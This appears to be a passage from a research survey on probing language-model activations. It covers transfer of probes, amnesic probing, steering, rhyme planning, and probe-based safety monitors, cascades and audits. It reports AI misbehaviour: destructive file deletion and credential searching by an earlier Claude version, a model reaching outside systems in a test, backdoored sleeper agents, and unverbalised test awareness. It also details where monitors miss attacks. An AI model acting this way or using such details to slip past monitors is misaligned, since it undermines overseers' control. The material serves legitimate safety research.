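Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found that probes for a very different property, how well someone writes in a foreign language, performed much worse on a new dataset. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, each labelled with a level from A1 (beginner) to C2, with the two highest levels merged. They trained five types of probe on vectors from seven language models. In one test, they mixed all the collections and held back 20% of the essays for testing. In the other, they left a whole collection out of training and tested the probe on it.

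They scored the probes with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays at level $i$ that the probe assigns to level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if its predictions were independent of the true levels. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one level.

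Average kappa was 0.587 on the mixed collections and 0.379 on collections left out of training. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan call this a 37.9% drop, which is a relative fall rather than one in percentage points. The figure doesn't quite match their other numbers. A fall from 0.587 to 0.379 is 35%, while the averages they list for the seven models imply a fall to 0.359, or 39%.

On the mixed collections, a probe could do fairly well by recognising which collection an essay came from. For instance, only 2 of the 806 Italian essays were above level B1, while 76% of the essays in one English collection were at B2 or higher. Recognising the source doesn't help with a collection the probe has never seen. On unseen collections, the score of a simple program that used only the lengths of the essay, its sentences and its words also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. The average probe's lead over this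 program shrank from 0.14 to between 0.02 and 0.04.

Not all of the drop is necessarily the probes' fault. If nearly all the essays in a collection are at two neighbouring levels, even random predictions from those levels are never far off, so a good probe has less room to beat them. Garg suggests accounting for such differences by comparing a probe's $R^2$ with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best possible prediction from the full input:

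$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. The probe predicted how precise the combined evidence was. On a different kind of data, it recovered about as much of the available information as before, although the fall in its $R^2$ from 0.64 to 0.40 would by itself suggest a failure to transfer. The ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen only from 0.01 to 0.09, so $U$ went from 0.78 to 0.82. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly, which isn't possible for essays because nobody knows how well a perfect reader could reproduce the original grades.

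### Building a probe that transfers

Contrasting pairs help if they break the link between the label and some other feature. A dataset balanced between true and false statements also needs a substantial share of negated statements, balanced in the same way, because every plain statement about a city's location can still be true exactly when the city and country match. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* applies the same principle to models' answers, balancing the labels so that features of the answer alone give no information about the correct label.

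Training a probe on varied data can break correlations that nobody thought to remove. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. The training data has to include the relevant kinds of example, as Checkervarty found for high-stakes conversations and instruction-following. The failures on sycophantic lies show that a collection that seems broad can easily miss one of these kinds.

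Researchers should also choose the layer by how well its probes transfer. In the experiment by Poulis and colleagues, ordinary test scores didn't show at which layers the probe worked on negations and at which it got them backwards. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* chose its layer by performance across domains. The final test then needs a dataset that wasn't used to train the probe or choose the layer. If a probe ranks new examples well but misclassifies many of them, a few labelled examples from the new source may be enough to correct its threshold.

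A second dataset is a weak test of a probe if it shares incidental patterns with the first. Garg examined conversations in which two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, had played users of different ages, genders and social classes. Other researchers had trained probes on these conversations to read the attributes from a model's activations. A classifier trained only on the wording of GPT-3.5's conversations identified the user's age group in Llama-2-Chat's conversations 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe could therefore have worked on both datasets even if all it read from the activations was which words the user had typed.

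## Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe is trained after the network has finished training, and nothing it learns changes the network. Belinkov calls this separation a main limitation of probing. The probe's score also doesn't depend on the later layers, which turn the vector into the network's output. A high score therefore shows that the vectors correlate with the property, but not that the later layers use it.

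Unused information can get into a vector in several ways. It may be left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues note, since each transformer block adds to its input vector. It may also be implied by information the network does need. A network that keeps track of the exact word "sold" also carries the information that the verb is in the past tense, even if its task doesn't involve tense.

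### Probing for a property that could not help

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training networks on data in which a property was useless. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense was the same in every example, it could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

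They then trained MLP probes on the sentence vectors to predict tense, using the task of Conneau and colleagues, and to predict whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for one of the encoders, a recurrent network that averages its states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Same value in all training pairs | Mixed values in training |
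|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Number of the subject | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| Number of the object | 75.5 | 76.1 |

Across four encoders, making tense useless for the task lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and sometimes raised it. The separation was imperfect because the automatic method for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with Conneau and colleagues' labels only 89% of the time. But we would expect a larger drop if the networks had encoded tense because the task required it.

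Much of the tense information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors and trained on the full collection, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. With random word vectors, accuracy was also about the same whether tense could help with the task (63.8%) or not (63.1%). Untrained networks can also score above chance, so these last figures don't prove that the networks learned tense from the task.

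A simpler experiment used strings of the letters *a* and *b*. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, even though the *c* was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on smaller networks, perhaps because they have less room for irrelevant information.

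### Removing a property from the vectors

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can change its vectors and see what happens to its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by removing the property:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a linear probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.
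4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

For a probe with weights $w$, the second step replaces each vector $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

This is a *projection*, which moves every vector straight onto the flat surface where the weighted sum is zero. For the tense probe with weights (2, −1), a past-tense sentence at (1, 0.5) has a weighted sum of 1.5. The squared length of $w$ is 5, so the formula subtracts 0.3 × (2, −1) and leaves (0.4, 0.8). A present-tense sentence at (0.2, 1) moves to (0.44, 0.88). Both now have a weighted sum of 0, so this probe can't distinguish them. In a space with many dimensions, another probe might still distinguish them, so the procedure repeats.

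Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In the experiment below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before they removed anything. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All scores are in percent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
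|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted the start of a phrase more accurately than a word's grammatical relation, yet removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the effect of removing that property, though six is a small sample for such a test.

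The errors also fit the property removed. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Part-of-speech information evidently helps BERT recognise when a gap needs a small grammatical word.

Removing a property may have no effect at one layer but matter at another. When words were hidden from BERT, removing phrase boundaries had its largest effect in layers 5 to 7 of 12, so the model may have finished using them before the last layer. Removing parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read them accurately only towards the end of the network. The layer where a probe scores best is therefore not necessarily the one where the network uses the information.

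Barez and colleagues point out another reason an unchanged output doesn't prove that a property is unused. The network may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by a different route. Also, the projection removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may be able to recover the rest.

### Did the removal destroy something else?

The most serious objection to the large effects in the table is that the procedure removed far more than the property. The vectors in this version of BERT have 768 activations, and the procedure removed 738 directions to eliminate grammatical relations. That left very little for predicting a word, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

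Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared the original method with two that remove fewer directions. For each class, *mean projection* subtracts the average vector of all other words from the class's average vector and removes the resulting direction. For grammatical relations, this removes 41 directions instead of hundreds. *LEACE* also uses the labels to find a small set of directions to remove, and has been proven to leave no linear information about the property.

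The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which again starts at 94.1%. The figures in brackets are for the same number of random directions.

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech (45 classes) | Part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

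With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the drop in performance was not evidence that BERT used those two. The newer methods made the properties almost as hard for a linear probe to predict as the original method did, and with them targeted removal always did more harm than random removal. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations to predict words, but removing them lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, rather than the 87 that Elazar and colleagues measured.

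Random directions are a rather lenient control, because they may carry less information of any kind than directions chosen with labels. Both groups therefore also gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. If only the property was missing, the labels should restore accuracy. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. After repeated projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got only 87% for grammatical relations, so that method had destroyed other information as well. The retraining makes this check somewhat lenient too, since Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels and retraining improved even the undamaged model by 3 to 4 points.

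### Adding a direction instead

*Steering* pushes the vectors along a direction instead of flattening them:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction, such as a probe's weights or a difference of means, and $\alpha$ sets how far and which way to move the vector along $v$. With the difference-of-means direction (1, −0.5) for the past tense and $\alpha$ = 1, a present-tense sentence at (0.2, 1) moves to (1.2, 0.5), and the probe now labels it past. The arithmetic guarantees this new label, so the experiment is to let the network continue from the altered vector and see whether its output also changes, for example to the past tense.

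In an early example that Belinkov describes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) trained a probe to predict whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then adjusted a language model's vectors to improve the probe's predictions. The model's word predictions changed little in general, but it got better at choosing the right verb form in sentences designed to test this, so the model did use what the probe had found.

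Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, allows a sharper test because the rules determine which moves are legal on any board. If the network uses its representation of the board, changing a disc in that representation should make newly legal moves more likely and newly illegal moves less likely. When researchers made such changes, the predicted moves did fit the altered board, which is evidence that the network uses the information the probe decoded.

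### Planned rhymes

For ordinary language models, the agreement is less reliable. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models choose a rhyme before they start writing the line that ends with it. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second, which might end in "night". They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the vectors at earlier tokens.

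In the largest models of three families, probes at the line break, after which the model starts to write, predicted the rhyme word clearly better than probes at the first word of the new line. A general tendency to encode words that far ahead doesn't explain this result. The rhyme word came about eight tokens later on average, and in ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

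To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui ran a second prompt in which "fear" replaced "fright". They copied the vector at the line break from this run into the first run and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". This is called *activation patching*. The table shows how often the patching worked when they replaced the vectors of all layers at one token, using five pairs of prompts with 20 attempts each.

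| Model | Replacing the last word's vectors | Replacing the line break's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which the rhyme could be both decoded at the line break and reliably changed by intervening there. In the 13 other models that Ma and Rui tested, including smaller versions of Gemma, the intervention produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Those models apparently take the rhyme from the word "fright" when they generate the rhyming word. Attention can copy information about the rhyme to the line break even if the model doesn't use it there to plan, and a probe could decode it in either case.

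In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's vector one layer at a time worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, where replacing the line break's vector began to work. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33, with a confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because there were only five pairs of prompts, but steering with ten rhyme sounds and many more prompts showed the same pattern in all three large models.

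### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares the same directions as detectors and as steering vectors, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions are for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The study measures the effect of steering in two ways. One is to ask the model whether a transcript shows the behaviour. If $d$ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", the effect on transcripts without the behaviour is

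$$\text{NIE} = \frac{d_{\text{steered}} - d_{\text{without}}}{d_{\text{with}} - d_{\text{without}}}$$

This *normalised indirect effect* is 0 if steering doesn't change the model's answers, and 1 if steering moves them all the way to the answers the model gives for transcripts that show the behaviour. For the other measure, the steered model writes a reply and another language model scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.

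The best detector was often not the best steering direction. On real conversations labelled by their stakes, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the difference of means. But steering at a coefficient of 2, twice the distance between the class averages, had an effect of 1.34 with the difference of means and only 0.32 with logistic regression.

Suppose, for example, that one activation is the sum of a signal for high stakes and a signal for the topic, and another activation carries only the topic signal. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation cancels the topic. The difference of means is along (1, 0), because only the first activation differs on average between the classes. Steering along the difference of means would change only the stakes signal, but steering along the probe's weights would also change the topic signal.

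The two measures of effect also gave different results. On those conversations, the average score for the model's own replies rose from 1.67 to at most 2.38, although its judgements of transcripts had changed a lot. On examples like the training data, the score for replies rose from 4.08 without steering to 7.54. For deception, the replies hardly changed on either of the two new datasets. In the sycophancy test on arithmetic, steering with a coefficient of 1 raised the score for sycophantic replies from about 1 to 9.4, while the model's judgements moved in the opposite direction. Each of these scores is an average over only 24 replies, and the study didn't compare the scoring model with human raters.

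So how well a direction detected a concept only partly matched its effect on the model. The directions usually influenced how the model judged a transcript, which is evidence that they are more than by-products, but a direction that detected deception well did not make the model deceive. High stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20 of 32, but the model's judgment of them was easiest to influence in layers 6 to 10, perhaps because more layers can act on a change made early.

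### Emotion probes in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview reports a case in which probe readings and interventions matched. Anthropic built linear probes for emotion concepts by comparing the model's activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. It used these probes to study an earlier version of the model, which sometimes took destructive actions while programming, such as deleting files without being asked.

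The researchers cut real transcripts off just before a destructive action and let the model continue many times. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and reason, and more likely to do something destructive. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered runs, destructive actions also tended to follow higher readings for positive emotions and lower readings for negative ones, compared with similar transcripts in which the model stopped to think.

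The probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user, and mostly reflect the current passage. The experiments show that representations of emotion concepts affect the model's behaviour, but Anthropic doesn't treat the probe readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.

Another result in the same document shows that a correlation may not even show the direction of an effect. A sparse autoencoder feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening the feature reduced the searching, and the model more often refused the task and called it unsafe. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then went about the task in ordinary ways. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, and that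 the second part has more influence when the feature is strong.

### Vectors the network would never compute

Steering and removal can both produce vectors unlike any the network computes on its own. The later layers never learned to handle such vectors, so we may learn little from their response about how the network normally works. In the steering study, large coefficients often made the text incoherent. In the sycophancy test, steering along the difference of means with a coefficient of 2 produced replies with the lowest possible coherence score. Barez and colleagues add that an intervention can affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use.

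Patching reduces the problem because the network computed the new vector for a real prompt. The combination is still artificial, since the rest of the text keeps its old vectors. Ma and Rui therefore checked whether any disturbance at the last word would produce the new rhyme. They replaced that word's vector with zeros, or with a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared, whereas the proper replacement produced it up to 96% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and 90% in Qwen3-32B.

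A specific result like this is much better evidence than a general loss of performance. Many kinds of damage could make a network worse at predicting words, but random damage is very unlikely to make it choose a word that rhymes with "fear", or an Othello move that is legal only on the altered board. Small changes are also more convincing than large ones, provided the output stays coherent.

### What a probe adds to an intervention

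An intervention alone doesn't show whether the network ever does by itself what the researcher made it do. A probe can help because it reads unaltered runs. If the property varies along a direction in ordinary use, and a modest change along that direction changes the output as expected for that property, the network probably uses the information at that point. The emotion readings before destructive actions are useful for this reason. If a probe succeeds but a careful intervention has no effect, the information may be a by-product, or the network may have another copy of it.

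Even with both methods, researchers can't tell how the network uses the information. To find out, they have to trace it from one part of the network to the next. Ma and Rui did this for the rhymes in Gemma-3-27B by letting a changed rhyme word affect the line break only through selected attention heads. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

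## How are probes used to monitor and audit AI models?

Companies that offer language models want to catch some conversations as they happen, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. They often use a second language model to read the text, which is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe needs much less computation because it reuses activations that the monitored model already computes. In Llama-3.3-70B, each token's vector has 8,192 activations, so a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate monitor with 8 billion weights.

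Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They compared the probes with separate classifiers that needed 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the monitored model. The best linear probes performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers. The researchers gave only an illustrative figure of 0.1% for the probes' compute, because the model's design is confidential.

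McKenzie and colleagues found a similar advantage for probes that detect high-stakes conversations. The probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on the test datasets, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. Larger language models did better. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 43% for the best probe. Single words caused some of the probe's false alarms. For example, it flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same message without "emergency".

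Probes often lose accuracy on new kinds of data, but they are easy to update. McKenzie and colleagues' probes improved after further training on just 32 labelled conversations from the new setting. Inputs designed to mislead a probe also lower its accuracy. Neither study systematically tested its probes against people trying to defeat them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100 is correct.

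In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations is harmful and the probe flags a share $s$ of the harmful and $f$ of the harmless ones, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are true} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the alarms to be true in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. A probe with a high AUROC may not be able to reach that rate while still catching most harmful conversations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a detector can have an AUROC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content, and that acting on the output of one with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an AI agent less successful.

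False alarms do much less harm if an alarm only sends the conversation to a larger, more accurate classifier, an arrangement called a *cascade*. In the example, the larger classifier would process about 1% of the conversations. If it flagged 95% of the harmful ones among those and 1% of the harmless ones, 94 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated errors, which is optimistic because the larger classifier may misclassify some of the same conversations as the probe.

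A cascade runs the probe on every conversation and the larger classifier only on those the probe passes on. If the probe takes 0.1% as much compute as the monitored model and the larger classifier takes as much as the model itself, passing on 1% of conversations brings the total to 0.1% + 1% = 1.1% of the model's compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, a cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every conversation, without performing significantly worse.

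### Combining token scores in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers probed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts up to about a million tokens. Their probes score each token, and most of the work went into finding a good way to combine the scores.

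Averaging a probe's token scores works for short prompts but fails for long ones. Suppose each harmful token scores 4 and each harmless one −1. A prompt with 20 of each has an average of 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. If the same 20 harmful tokens are part of a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9999, and the probe doesn't flag it.

An attention probe may not solve the problem. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.2% in the long one.

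Kramár and colleagues' *MultiMax* probe avoids this dilution by taking the highest token score. It does this for several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_h \max_j\, v_h \cdot y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is token $j$'s vector after a small MLP, and $v_h$ contains the weights of head $h$. The score no longer falls as a prompt gets longer. But each additional token could get a misleadingly high score, so a long, harmless prompt can cause a false alarm.

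The design they selected is a compromise. It calculates an attention-weighted average for every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

where $s_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. In the example, some stretches contain only harmful tokens, so the result is 4 however long the prompt is. A single harmless token that scores 4 by mistake, among nine that score −1, gives only −0.5 if the weights are equal.

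The table compares these methods on long prompts, in percent. Cunningham and colleagues had introduced the moving average for the same problem. It adds half of each new token's score to half of the previous average, and the probe uses the highest average. The last column covers all the tests, including short prompts, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

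| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.76 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe, ten-token stretches | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading the text | 55.41 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
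| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The selected probe's overall error is comparable to the language models', and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much. On short attacks, the probe and Flash both missed 8.58%. On attacks that develop over several conversation turns, the probe missed 26.25% and Flash 13.51%. The probe's training data contained only 41 such conversations, which may partly explain its higher miss rate.

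An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. The best design also took maximum scores across tokens, and its error was 2.53%, too close to the selected probe's to say which is better.

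### Cascades in use

Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies the prompts with scores in between.

The best cascade had a lower error than either classifier alone and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the figure as 3%. A cascade could have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that Flash would get wrong. The error bars are wide, however, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy. Google used these findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini.

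Anthropic uses a similar system, in which a linear probe screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a combination of a probe and a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds about 1% more computation, down from 23.7% for the company's first system. In a month of use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Probes account for only part of the reduction in computation, since a cascade without probes had already cut the computation of an earlier design by a factor of 5.4, according to the technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

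Companies also monitor their own unreleased models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026 after a model accessed outside systems during a test. According to SecurityWeek, the new monitoring runs activation classifiers on every token a model generates and passes anomalies to automated investigators, which check for data theft, unauthorised access and other misbehaviour.

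### Finding the harmful part of a session

An AI agent may work for hours, and a mostly harmless session can still include a harmful step. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for such sessions at the company Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network, so its score can depend on what came earlier. They divided the sessions into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages.

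Each monitor's threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. The probe also flagged more of the harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. The two were almost equal at detecting that a session contained something harmful, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3.

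The probe was trained extensively for this task, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model working from instructions, so this comparison doesn't show that activations are more informative than text. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

Probes trained with only one label per session were slightly better at recognising harmful sessions than similar probes trained with labels for individual passages, but much worse at finding the harmful passages. A company that wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment therefore needs labels for the individual steps.

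Alfano and colleagues also measured how much the probe slowed the system. With 64 users at once, it reduced the amount of text the system could generate by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own. Sharing also raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The slowdown comes mainly from moving the activations and waiting for the scores, since the probe's arithmetic takes almost no time.

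### Probes for planted misbehaviour

In an audit, researchers examine a model for hidden problems, often before its release. They rarely have confirmed examples of the misbehaviour they are looking for, so they test their methods on models they have trained to misbehave. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used models that write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when it gives 2024.

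The probe used only two training examples. Each contains the question of whether the model is a helpful AI, answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction is the "no" vector minus the "yes" vector. Neither example mentions the year or computer code. Yet before the model had written anything, the probe distinguished prompts that would trigger the flaws from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993.

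The same method found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. But directions derived from questions with obviously true or false answers also worked surprisingly well, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly.

The researchers found that in the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave accounted for more of the variation between coding prompts than any other factor. Many directions will pick up a difference that large. The researchers suspect that the training that planted the behaviour may have caused this difference, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it. The high AUROC is therefore good evidence that the probe works on these models, but weak evidence that it would catch deception that arose naturally.

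### Does the model recognise a test?

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Asking the model whether it is being tested may suggest the idea, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used probes instead in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They trained a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3.3-70B's vectors for "yes" and "no" answers to questions about whether it was being tested.

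The probe distinguished test prompts from real use with an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length alone scored 0.584, and a probe trained on "yes" and "no" without the questions scored 0.682. When applied to four sets of prompts designed to test for deception, the probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the respective sets as tests, which suggests that many of them look artificial.

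However, tests often have a distinctive format, such as multiple-choice questions, and a probe may respond to the format instead of the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B and warns that such probes can overstate how well a model understands its situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could separate test prompts from others at some layers of all six models it examined, while the models' outputs only partly reflected the difference. To show that a model recognises tests, researchers would have to compare test and non-test prompts in the same format.

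Planted behaviour can also be hard to detect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried ten probes on a model built to be aware of being tested without saying so. The best probe's median AUROC over four datasets was 0.661. Several directions based on contrasting examples did about as well as guessing, although that approach had worked well for the planted security flaws.

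### Describing activations in words

A probe can detect only a property that someone has thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a method that doesn't require choosing one. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the error

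$$\lVert h - \text{reconstruction}(z) \rVert^2$$

so the verbaliser has to put as much information about the vector as possible into words. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. The finished reconstructors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated only the questions into English. A probe for "the user is Russian" could have found the same thing, but the researchers would have had no reason to train one.

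The descriptions also mentioned being tested when the model's own text did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted a transcript if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among ordinary coding sessions, 2 out of 50 counted, and both were about designing tests. More realistic test prompts tended to lower the count. The method therefore seems to detect test awareness, though the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

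The main drawback is that the descriptions often contain false details. For instance, the description produced from a text about a Korean dynasty can name a historical source that the text never mentions. The researchers found general themes more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens more reliable than isolated ones. The verbaliser could also infer things that the vector doesn't encode, which a linear probe is much less able to do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique, argues that an explanation of an internal state has to be verifiable, which is difficult when nobody can observe what a model suspects.

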